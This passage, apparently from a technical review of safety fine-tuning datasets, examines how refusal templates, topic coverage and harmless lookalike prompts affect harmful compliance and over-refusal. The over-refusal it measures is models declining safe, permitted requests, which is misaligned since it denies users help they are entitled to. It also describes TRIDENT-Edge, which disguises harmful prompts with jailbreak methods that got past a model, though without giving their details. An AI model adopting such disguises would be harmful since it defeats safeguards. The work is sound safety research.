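In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the question in the title, the team fine-tuned four other models, including the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which already had some safety training. With 100 examples, balanced refusals scored 0.70 versus 0.83 for random ones on Llama 3 Instruct, and 0.97 versus 1.09 on Qwen2.5 Instruct. The balanced refusals also had the lower average in the other six comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of examples matters for more than one model. To show how much forgetting the examples prevented, the team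 would also have needed each model's score before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on general data alone.

### Why repetition teaches refusal quickly

Selecting refusals from this dataset also selects answers with a repetitive structure. Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of 2,163 answers (89%) open with a refusal sentence and then give reasons.

Repetition probably makes refusal easier to learn. SFT raises the probability of every token in the answer, so 100 answers that begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot" train the model on the same few tokens 100 times. Once the model has written those words, a refusal is by far the most likely continuation. It only has to learn when to write them, and an alarming word in the prompt is a good enough signal. The harm score then falls quickly, but over-refusal rises.

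Kim and Kim looked for this signal by removing words from harmless prompts and measuring how much the model's choice of first token changed. They inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. In the model trained with the stock sentence, a risky word had the most influence in 61% of them. In the model trained only on reasons, the influential words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 78 of the 79.

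They also changed the opening of the safety answers while keeping the reasons as similar as possible. These are the over-refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest:

| Safety answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|
| The usual refusal sentence, then reasons | 61% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 56% |
| One of 15 different refusal sentences, then reasons | 45% |
| Reasons, then the refusal sentence | 40% |
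| Reasons only | 29% |

All five models complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a test of direct requests. Varying the refusal sentence therefore removed about half of the extra over-refusal without measurably reducing safety on that test. The thank-you result is the most informative because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. It appeared only before safety answers, so the model could learn to follow it with a warning, as it would with "I'm sorry".

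Repetition in the reasons for refusing also seems to matter. Kim and Kim compared reasons that named the requested act with versions that replaced it with phrases such as "this kind of behavior". Naming the act reduced over-refusal on XSTest by 12 to 14 points in all four model families, but compliance with harmful prompts rose by one to five points on the two direct tests. Part of the benefit may come from the extra information that naming the act provides, rather than from the variety.

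*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers a more general explanation of why the two kinds of refusal rise together. It compares gradients, the directions in which individual examples push a model's weights during training. The gradients for harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes are very similar, so a step that makes the model refuse one also tends to make it refuse the other. Giving every harmful prompt the same refusal probably adds to the problem, because the answer is then less specific to the request.

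### Repetition in larger datasets

Newer safety datasets are also more repetitive than general data, though less so than a headline figure suggests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 general ones. One of their measures divides the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of such sequences:

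| Dataset | Answers only | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| WildGuardMix | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Tulu 3, safety part | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Tulu 3, general part | 20.5% | 33.8% |

In the safety part of Tulu 3, adding the prompts doubles the variety, which fits Liu and colleagues' description of varied prompts with templated refusals. The average for the three safety datasets is 10.1%. The introduction to Liu and colleagues' paper gives it as 4.8%, which is the figure for WildJailbreak alone.

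Even the corrected gap may be too large, because the general data mixes languages, which increases variety for reasons unrelated to refusal templates. Several of its most common three-word sequences are in Spanish. "I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times in the safety part of Tulu 3, or at most about once in every 20 answers, while 89% of answers in the older dataset open with a refusal.

The evidence that this repetition causes over-refusal is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety data rose from 0% to 40%. A rate of 63% without any safety data is hard to believe, because the corresponding model in the WildJailbreak study refused 8.4%. Liu and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure of *Tulu 3*, which scores XSTest by overall accuracy, so a higher number is better. A model that answered every prompt would score 56%, because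 250 of the 450 prompts are safe. The rise from 63% to 84% may therefore be an improvement in accuracy that was mislabelled as an increase in false refusals.

Their explanation has a similar problem. They found that safety data changed the geometry of the model's internal activations, and argued that it concentrated too much of the variation in a few directions. To correct this, they added a term to the training loss. If $s_j$ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction $j$, with the directions ordered from most variation to least, the term is a constant weight times

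$$-(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k)$$

for a small number $k$. Training lowers the loss, and because of the minus sign this term gets lower as the variation becomes more concentrated. As written, the correction encourages what the abstract blames for false refusals. It still raised the XSTest score of a model with one billion weights from 0.51 to 0.86, so the method may work, but probably not for the reason given.

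Kim and Kim's experiments are much better evidence about repetition because they changed the answers and kept the prompts fixed. Their results don't contradict the advantage that Pham and colleagues found for refusals, since an answer that gives only reasons still withholds help. A developer could choose harmful prompts from a wide range of topics, answer them with specific reasons and no stock opening, and add harmless prompts that resemble them. Both teams worked with the same dataset, so testing this combination against ordinary refusals would take little extra work.

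## Whether training on one harm topic protects against others

Pham and colleagues drew refusal examples evenly from 14 harm topics, but by 350 examples this worked hardly better than choosing them at random. This may be because a model that learns to refuse harmful prompts on a few topics also refuses them on the rest.

Experiments mostly support the view that refusal is one skill shared across harm topics, with some parts specific to each topic. To the extent that the skill is shared, a developer can train on a few topics and expect protection on the others. But if a topic needs its own knowledge, as Tan and colleagues argued for prompts about obscure drugs, omitting it from the safety data leaves a gap in protection. The tendency to refuse also spreads across topics much more readily than the ability to tell which requests should be refused.

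### How a transfer table separates the two

To build a transfer table, researchers train one model per topic on equal numbers of examples and test each model on every topic. In this invented example, a model trained without safety data has an unsafe rate of 60% on each of the three topics. The table shows what the unsafe rates might be after training, first if refusal is a single skill and then if each topic needs its own knowledge.

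| Trained on | One skill: fraud | One skill: weapons | One skill: hate | Separate: fraud | Separate: weapons | Separate: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% | 8% | 9% | 5% | 54% | 57% |
| Weapons | 7% | 5% | 8% | 55% | 5% | 58% |
| Hate | 9% | 8% | 5% | 58% | 56% | 5% |

A simple measure of transfer is the share of the possible improvement that a model gets without training on the tested topic:

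$$T = \frac{u_0 - u_{\text{out}}}{u_0 - u_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $u_0$ is the unsafe rate before safety training, $u_{\text{out}}$ is the rate after training that leaves the topic out, and $u_{\text{in}}$ is the rate after training that includes it. For the fraud-trained model tested on weapons, $T$ is $(60-8)/(60-5)$, or 95%, if refusal is one skill, and 11% if it isn't.

A model can also reach 100% by refusing everything, so the table needs matching results on harmless prompts. Most studies of transfer don't report these results for every topic.

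### Training on harassment or illegal activity alone

The most direct test comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on Alpaca to follow instructions, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench prompts. They then trained copies of it, each on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. Depending on the copy, the safety examples covered many topics, only harassment, or only illegal activity.

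The team repeated this with four sets of principles, based on consequences, duties, virtues and deference to humans. A larger model wrote safe answers that followed each set. These are the unsafe rates, averaged here across the four versions:

| Test topic | No safety data | Many topics | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 10.1% | 39.3% | 9.0% |
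| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 9.1% | 26.7% | 20.5% |
| Illegal activity | 93.2% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Harassment | 85.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| All 240 prompts | 92.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 13.1% |

Two of these cells are clean tests of an unseen topic. Two language models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the team removed. The same check found no misinformation among 700 prompts about illegal activity. $T$ is about 67% from harassment to chemical and biological harm and 86% from illegal activity to misinformation, with the many-topic model as the reference.

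Training only on harassment protected substantially against other harms, but the harassment-only models still gave almost four times as many harmful answers about chemical and biological topics as the models trained on many topics.

Training on illegal activity seems to close this gap completely. However, the team didn't screen the illegal activity prompts for chemical and biological content, and the two topics probably overlap. For example, one prompt filed under chemical and biological harm is about where to buy party drugs. Illegal activity also covers a wider range of acts than harassment, which may explain why training on it protected better overall.

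How well the protection spread also depended on the content of the safe answers. After harassment-only training, the unsafe rate on misinformation was 9.3% with virtue-based answers and 51.9% with deference-based answers. Training on plain refusals might transfer differently, since the study's answers gave general moral reasons that could apply to almost any topic. The study did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of the protection could be over-refusal.

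*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, also behaved safely on harm categories absent from its safety training. Training it on the text-only dataset by Bianchi and colleagues made it safer on text prompts but was not enough for images. Models trained only on WildJailbreak's direct prompts still failed on more than half of its adversarial ones. Safety training may therefore carry over to a new topic more easily than to a new form of prompt.

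### Harms specific to a region

Some prompts are harmful for reasons that only people from a particular place would fully understand. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on widely recognised harms protects against these local harms. Native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labelled each as global or local. The global prompts include a question about how many detergent capsules would kill someone, and the local ones include a question in Filipino about why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education.

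The team trained an 8-billion-weight multilingual model in six of the languages, with safety data making up 15% of the mix. It used global prompts, local prompts or both, and applied either SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO. The unsafe rates were as follows, with the starting rates worked out from the reported reductions:

| Safety data | Local harms, SFT | Local harms, DPO | Global harms, SFT | Global harms, DPO |
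|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Global data improved results on local harms 97% as much as local data did with SFT, and 83% as much with DPO. A model may not need much local knowledge for many of these prompts. For example, it can object to a question about why a group shouldn't be educated even if it has no information about the group.

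Training with DPO on local harms alone gave the best results, even on global harms. Combining local and global examples did slightly worse than using either alone, though the result should have fallen in between if local examples were simply better. Differences in the amount of data or chance variation between training runs could explain these results, so it is risky to conclude that developers should train only on local harms.

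GPT-4, the judge, also missed much of the harmful content that human annotators found. It flagged 14.4% of the DPO model's answers as harmful, while the annotators flagged 30.5%. Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is less reliable on local harms.

All the versions had safety data in every test language, so the experiment doesn't show whether English safety data protects speakers of other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. It found that literal and culturally adapted prompts in the same language had similar internal representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. This correlational evidence suggests that an unfamiliar language may be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar culture.

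### Adding refusals for one topic at a time

In February 2026, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu described a method for strengthening refusal on a single topic in a finished model, in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. The method changes less than 5% of the model's weights, chosen for their role in refusing prompts on that topic. They made separate versions for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content, then tested each version on all five. Health and legal content includes requests for unqualified medical or legal advice.

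The test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 prompts in 44 categories. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google:

| Test prompts | Before | Crime version | Hate version | Health version | Legal version | Sexual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Hate | 65.0% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Health | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
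| Legal | 30.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Sexual | 70.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

Sexual content is the only topic on which the version trained on that topic refused the most prompts. On legal prompts, the crime version refused 95% and the legal version 75%. Transfer was even broader in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where every version refused at least 80% of the prompts on every topic. The health figures are very rough, because SORRY-Bench has an average of ten prompts per category and the health scores move in steps of ten points.

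Hate was the weakest topic to train on in both models. On Llama, the hate version refused 86.2% of hate prompts, while the four other versions refused 95% or more. Harassment was also the weaker of the two training topics in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues. But Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of the change separately for each topic, so the hate version may have had a weaker change.

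Both models had already been through safety training, and Llama refused 75% of SORRY-Bench prompts before any changes. The method may therefore have strengthened an existing general refusal mechanism, whereas Del Pinal and colleagues taught refusal on one topic from scratch. The results also come from a single training run per version.

This much transfer isn't clearly desirable. The versions refused few harmless prompts (1.0% to 11.2% across the two models), but a developer who only wanted Gemma to refuse help with crime would also get a model that refuses 95% of prompts asking for legal advice, up from 30%. SORRY-Bench counts that increase as an improvement, but it would be a drawback for a developer who wants the model to give legal advice.

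### Shared and topic-specific signals inside models

The overlap between the weights that Kasliwal and colleagues selected for different topics helps explain the transfer. For each pair of topics, they compared the top 20% of candidate weights in Llama. On average, 57% of the weights selected for at least one topic were selected for both, compared with about 11% for two random selections of the same size.

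Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how models write harmful answers, not how they refuse, and found similar sharing. Disabling about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in three Llama and Qwen models sharply reduced their harmful answers and left most general abilities largely intact.

When the team selected these weights using only malware prompts, harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content also decreased. The team had first removed prompts that belonged to both the training and the test topic, so that a request for malware that steals personal data, for example, couldn't create a link between malware and privacy. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

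The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, so recognising a harmful request and writing a harmful answer depend on partly different weights. This limits what the study implies for safety data, because a model that uses the same mechanism to write different kinds of harmful answers may still fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Safety training may create much of this shared mechanism. Orgad and colleagues found the mechanism easier to separate from general abilities in safety-trained models than in base models, and the separation grew gradually across the training stages of Olmo 3, especially after preference training. They couldn't rule out that any additional training has this effect, although instruction training alone did not produce it in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Del Pinal and colleagues started from a Mistral model without safety training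 and still saw wide transfer, so the mechanism probably doesn't have to exist beforehand.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for what is left of each topic once the shared part is gone. They used the 11 CatQA topics and pairs of closely matched prompts, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and the same plan for tomatoes. The average difference in a model's internal activations between the harmful and harmless prompts gives a vector $v_c$ for topic $c$. Pairs from all topics together give a general harm vector, and $\hat v_g$ is that vector scaled to length one. The topic-specific part is

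$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g,$$

which has no component along the general harm vector.

Park and colleagues then added each topic-specific part to the model's activations while it processed harmless prompts. If a part carries only subject matter, the model should still classify the prompts as harmless. The parts for hate and adult content made all three models much more likely to classify harmless prompts as harmful. The parts for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, while those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The order of the topics by size of effect was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

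For the last group, the harm signal appears to be mostly the shared one, so training on other topics should protect well against that group. Hate has a stronger harm signal of its own. That might be why training on hate or harassment protected less well against other topics in the two earlier experiments, though nobody has tested the connection.

The same experiment shows that a model can judge a prompt harmful and still answer it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate signal raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of prompts. The signal for illegal activity raised the rate by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. Training that helps a model identify harm on a new topic may therefore not make it refuse prompts on that topic.

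Refusal signals also differ by topic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the internal direction associated with refusal for several categories. Directions from different samples of one category were almost identical, and more alike than directions from different categories. This shows that topic information is present, but not that the model uses it. Park and colleagues provide better evidence that it matters, because the model's behaviour changed when they changed the signal.

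Part of the refusal signal isn't specific to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states. Those trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals caused by missing knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on missing-knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. A model's habit of declining questions it can't answer is therefore probably not enough for it to identify dangerous ones.

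How well a harm signal carries over to a new topic also depends on how hard it is to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), classifiers separated the two almost perfectly across 14 BeaverTails categories, even though they were not trained on the category being tested. XSTest was harder because its safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording.

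### Teaching a boundary inside one topic

Good judgement on a new topic means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A lower unsafe rate is evidence only that the model refuses harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that rate can be on its own in a study of political persuasion, where a developer might want a model to refuse targeted manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election.

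They first trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of harmful political prompts, with no harmless examples. The model's refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its average unsafe rate on three general harm tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The training transferred almost perfectly by the unsafe rate alone, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

Over-refusal this high could account for much of the apparent transfer, but a model can be safe without it. ThinkSafe, the earlier method the team built on, trained the same model on general harmful prompts and benign data. Its published results average 5.6% on the same three harm tests, with over-refusal of 1.2%.

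To teach the boundary directly, López-Ávila and colleagues had a language model turn harmful political prompts into pairs with the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. They then added about 5,000 of the harmless halves to the training data. On 1,539 held-out pairs, the results were:

| Training data | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused |
|---|---|---|
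| Without boundary examples | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With boundary examples | 4.16% | 87.72% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the deployment. A developer building a civics tutor would probably accept it, while one setting a boundary around weapons might not.

In a separate comparison, the team replaced the answers to harmless prompts, which had come from an outside dataset, with ones that Qwen3-8B had written and a classifier had checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and the unsafe rate rose modestly. Either the new source or the checking could be responsible.

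The held-out pairs came from an earlier collection of political prompts, but the same process generated both sets, and the team had not finished checking them for near-duplicates. The results also cover one topic and mainly one model. López-Ávila and colleagues built a similar dataset about religion but report no experiments with it. Training a model on the political pairs and testing it on the religious ones would show whether learning a boundary in one topic helps a model find the boundary in another.

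## TRIDENT, STAR-1 and Less is Safer: sets chosen for coverage

Training on one harm topic protects only partly against others, so a developer still has to decide how wide a range of harmful prompts to include. Researchers call this range coverage and define it in different ways. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) treats it as variety in the wording, purpose and disguise of the prompts. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) balances its examples across eight harm topics and keeps only 1,000. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Less is Safer (LIS), a set of 2,400 examples, and chooses its prompts by counting the features that each one activates inside a language model.

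The two small sets did well in their makers' experiments. There is much less evidence that coverage was the reason, because the sets also differ from the other sets tested in the answers they contain and in whether they include harmless prompts.

### TRIDENT: wording, purpose and disguise

Wu and colleagues started from the 14 harm topics of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For each topic, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote scenarios, such as one about an admired technology expert who secretly plans to exploit a large company. It then inferred the person's job, character and history, invented people connected to them, and wrote harmful requests in the voice of each. A politician and a hacker use different words and want different things, so the personas should make the requests more varied in wording and aim.

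Llama Guard removed harmless requests, and a check for shared phrases removed near-copies. GPT-4o mini then wrote the answers, with instructions to name the harm in a mild tone, show empathy and suggest something better. This produced the 26,311 examples in TRIDENT-Core. To make TRIDENT-Edge (18,773 examples), the team disguised Core prompts with six known jailbreak methods, one per prompt, and kept the disguised versions that got past Llama 3.1 8B.

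To measure the spread of purposes, Wu and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts into 100 categories and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of prompts in category $k$. A dataset spread evenly over all 100 would score 6.64. TRIDENT-Core scored 6.21, and six older datasets scored between 5.08 and 5.56. The measure favours TRIDENT somewhat, because the 100 categories are subdivisions of the 14 topics that the team used to generate it. But TRIDENT-Core was also the most evenly spread when the team sorted the prompts by two other researchers' topic lists.

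The ablations varied one property at a time and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the worst score on a five-point harm scale. These are the unsafe rates by that measure, averaged here over seven tests:

| Property varied | Training data | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No safety data | 26.9% |
| Wording | Core prompts that closely resemble each other | 19.1% |
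| Wording | Core prompts rewritten in simpler words | 19.0% |
| Wording | Core prompts chosen at random | 12.3% |
| Disguise | No safety data | 36.9% |
| Disguise | One method that rewords the prompt | 23.9% |
| Disguise | One method that makes several changes | 19.9% |
| Disguise | Edge prompts, using all six methods | 10.0% |

The wording and disguise experiments used different tests, so their rates aren't comparable with each other.

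The rewritten prompts give better evidence on the effect of wording because the rewriting was supposed to keep each prompt's purpose, whereas prompts that closely resemble each other probably also cover fewer harms. A gap of almost seven points suggests that varied vocabulary helps, unless the rewriting also made some requests vaguer.

To test the effect of purpose, the team compared training on two topics, violent and non-violent crime, with training on all 14. Both made the model safer on every topic. The two-topic model did slightly better than the 14-topic model on its own topics and worse on the others, much like the harassment-only models in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues. The two topics are also broader than they sound, because non-violent crime includes fraud, drugs, smuggling and threats.

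The disguise result is the least convincing because the Edge prompts were harder as well as more varied. They drew the most harmful kind of answer from Mistral-7B 83% of the time, compared with 25% to 48% for each of the six methods applied alone. Each Edge prompt uses one method, so an unfiltered mixture should have scored within that range. The higher figure almost certainly comes from keeping only disguises that had already worked on another model. Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single-method training sets, so the Edge model may have done better because it was trained on more effective attacks.

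In the main comparison, the team trained each model on 3,000 harmful prompts, adding TRIDENT-style answers to the datasets it treated as having none. The average unsafe rate over seven tests was 7.3% for TRIDENT-Edge and 10.4% for WildJailbreak, the strongest alternative. WildJailbreak did slightly better on two of the tests, and another test consisted of prompts from TRIDENT-Edge itself.

None of these experiments measured over-refusal, and TRIDENT has no harmless prompts. When Li and colleagues later trained a Llama model on all of TRIDENT-Edge, it refused about half of the harmless prompts in their tests.

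### STAR-1: a thousand clear cases

STAR-1 is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight topics: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property.

The team wrote a policy for each topic, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, received each prompt with its policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. In its trace, the model identifies the relevant harassment rule, considers whether any part of the request deserves help and refuses.

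GPT-4o then scored each example from 0 to 10 on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules and whether the reasoning was sound. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, Wang and colleagues gave each example a discard score

$$D(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x),$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source and $p_c$ is the share on the same topic. An example from a source that supplies 30% of the set, on a topic that makes up 25%, scores 0.075. If either share is below average, the score is zero, which protects rare topics and small sources. The team repeatedly removed the example with the highest score and recalculated. The final set is more balanced than the original 40,961 prompts but still uneven, because some topics had few examples with full marks.

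Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 points across five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, went from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest, with 32 billion, from 68.4% to 96.1%. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge fell by only 1.1 points. Part of that drop may be noise, since one test has only 30 questions and two more wrong answers on it would lower a model's average by 1.3 points. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a larger drop for the 8-billion-weight model on a different set of reasoning tests, from 67.7% to 64.5%.

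The ablations compared STAR-1 with a lower-scoring selection from the same 40,961 examples, with a version that had no reasoning traces, and with SafeChain, an older safety dataset for reasoning models. These are the shares of safe answers on four tests of harmful prompts:

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
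| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 without reasoning traces | 54.1% | 79.2% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Training on forty times as much SafeChain data improved safety by about five points or less, while models trained on 1,000 STAR-1 examples scored about 20 points higher than those trained on all of SafeChain. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for both datasets, so the difference has to come from the prompts, the policies or the scoring. The scoring explains some of it, since models trained on examples with an average score of 7.7 did 9 to 14 points worse than those trained on examples with full marks.

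The reasoning traces mattered most for the smallest model. Removing them lowered the score by 36 points at 1.5 billion weights, 14 at 7 billion and 5 for an 8B Llama model. The effect reversed in models that answer directly. An instruction-tuned Llama 8B gave 97.7% safe answers after training on the answers alone and 91.4% with the traces. The best safety data for one kind of model may therefore not be the best for another.

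Neither ablation tests coverage. Wang and colleagues could have tested it by comparing their balanced 1,000 examples with a random 1,000 of the 2,368 that got full marks, but they report no such comparison. STAR-1 therefore provides good evidence for the value of careful answers but little evidence on whether balancing the topics helped.

Wang and colleagues also left out borderline prompts because they wanted only prompts that almost everyone would consider harmful. GPT-4o put any prompt that fitted none of the eight topics under "Other", which included harmless requests and requests people might disagree about, such as political questions that countries treat differently. Leaving out borderline prompts makes the labels cleaner, but it gives the model no examples of where refusal should stop.

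The fine-tuned models started refusing too many of XSTest's safe prompts. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless lookalikes, and kept 915 of these after checking DeepSeek-R1's answers to them. Averaged over two models, adding the lookalikes raised the score for answering XSTest's safe prompts from 68.9% to 78.1%, with partial refusals counting as half. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Later researchers have treated the lookalikes as part of the dataset. For example, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses the combined set of about 2,000 examples as its STAR-1 baseline.

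### How LIS counts features

Topic labels require someone to draw up a list in advance. Li and colleagues instead took their categories from a language model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes these activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of content. The autoencoder in this study has 131,072 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with public descriptions such as "references to loopholes in laws or regulations" and "questions and question marks".

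The first step was to decide which features are related to safety. Li and colleagues counted a feature as active in a prompt if it responded to any of the prompt's tokens. For feature $j$, let $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ be the share of safety prompts that activate it and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ the share of general prompts that do. The score is the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}.$$

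A tiny constant, omitted here, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Log-odds can give rare harms high scores. Suppose a feature for nerve agents is active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones, while a feature for the word "how" is active in 60% and 50%. The nerve-agent feature scores 3.0 and the "how" feature scores 0.4, even though the frequencies differ by only 1.9 points for nerve agents and by 10 for "how".

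Li and colleagues treated every feature with a positive score as safety-related, so in this example "how" would count too. With TRIDENT-Edge as the safety data and Alpaca as the general data, 54,390 of the 77,291 features that TRIDENT-Edge activated had positive scores. A language model that read the features' descriptions labelled only 13.8% of those 54,390 as related to safety. Li and colleagues judged ten of the 50 highest-scoring features to be generic, including one for pedicures and beauty treatments. A feature that appears in a few safety prompts and never in Alpaca gets a very high score, whatever its subject. The method therefore measures coverage of whatever distinguishes TRIDENT from Alpaca, only some of which is related to harm.

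The next step was to choose prompts one at a time. At each step, the method takes the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{new safety features in } x}{\text{words in } x}.$$

In this invented example, there are four prompts to choose from:

| Prompt | Words | Safety features | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | fraud, tax, loopholes | **3/10 = 0.30** | – | – |
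| B | 8 | fraud, tax | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 15 | fraud, weapons, smuggling | 3/15 = 0.20 | **2/15 = 0.13** | – |
| D | 60 | fraud, tax, loopholes, weapons, smuggling, hacking | 6/60 = 0.10 | 3/60 = 0.05 | **1/60 = 0.02** |

The method picks prompt A first. B looked nearly as good, but it adds nothing once A is in the set. The method then picks C, followed by D to cover hacking. If it didn't divide by length, it would pick D first, and no other prompt would add anything.

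Li and colleagues divide by length because long prompts activate more features, and in TRIDENT-Edge the long prompts are often attacks. In the real data, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth of 18,773, while a repetitive 212-word request for an algorithm to justify violent protests ranked last.

This method selected 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 harmless ones from OR-Bench's larger collection. The team then made the harmless prompts harder to recognise as harmless. One model rewrote each prompt to sound riskier, a safety classifier checked whether it now looked unsafe, and a judge model rejected any version that had become actually harmful. One prompt originally asked for a strongly worded message to a public figure. The first rewrite asked how to track an official's private schedule, and the judge rejected it as stalking. The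 second asked how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval, and the judge accepted it. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 finished prompts.

The target answers to these prompts help with the harmless part, warn about the risk and decline anything dangerous, so training on them teaches the model some caution as well as compliance.

### What the two halves contribute

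The team tested each half of the dataset on a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on Alpaca, with no safety training. All three versions used 2,400 examples. Average safety ($S$) is 100% minus the average unsafe rate on six sets of harmful prompts, and correct handling ($H$) is 100% minus the average over-refusal rate on five sets of harmless ones. The combined score is $2SH/(S+H)$.

| Training data | Average safety | Correct handling of harmless prompts | Combined score |
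|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 97.9% | 43.5% | 60.3 |
| Over-refusal data only | 72.6% | 81.9% | 77.0 |
| Half of each | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with harmless ones lowered the safety score by 2.3 points and raised the score on harmless prompts by 28.8. This is a much better tradeoff than in STAR-1, where adding harmless examples lowered safety by 3.7 points and raised the score on harmless prompts by 9.2, though the models and tests differ.

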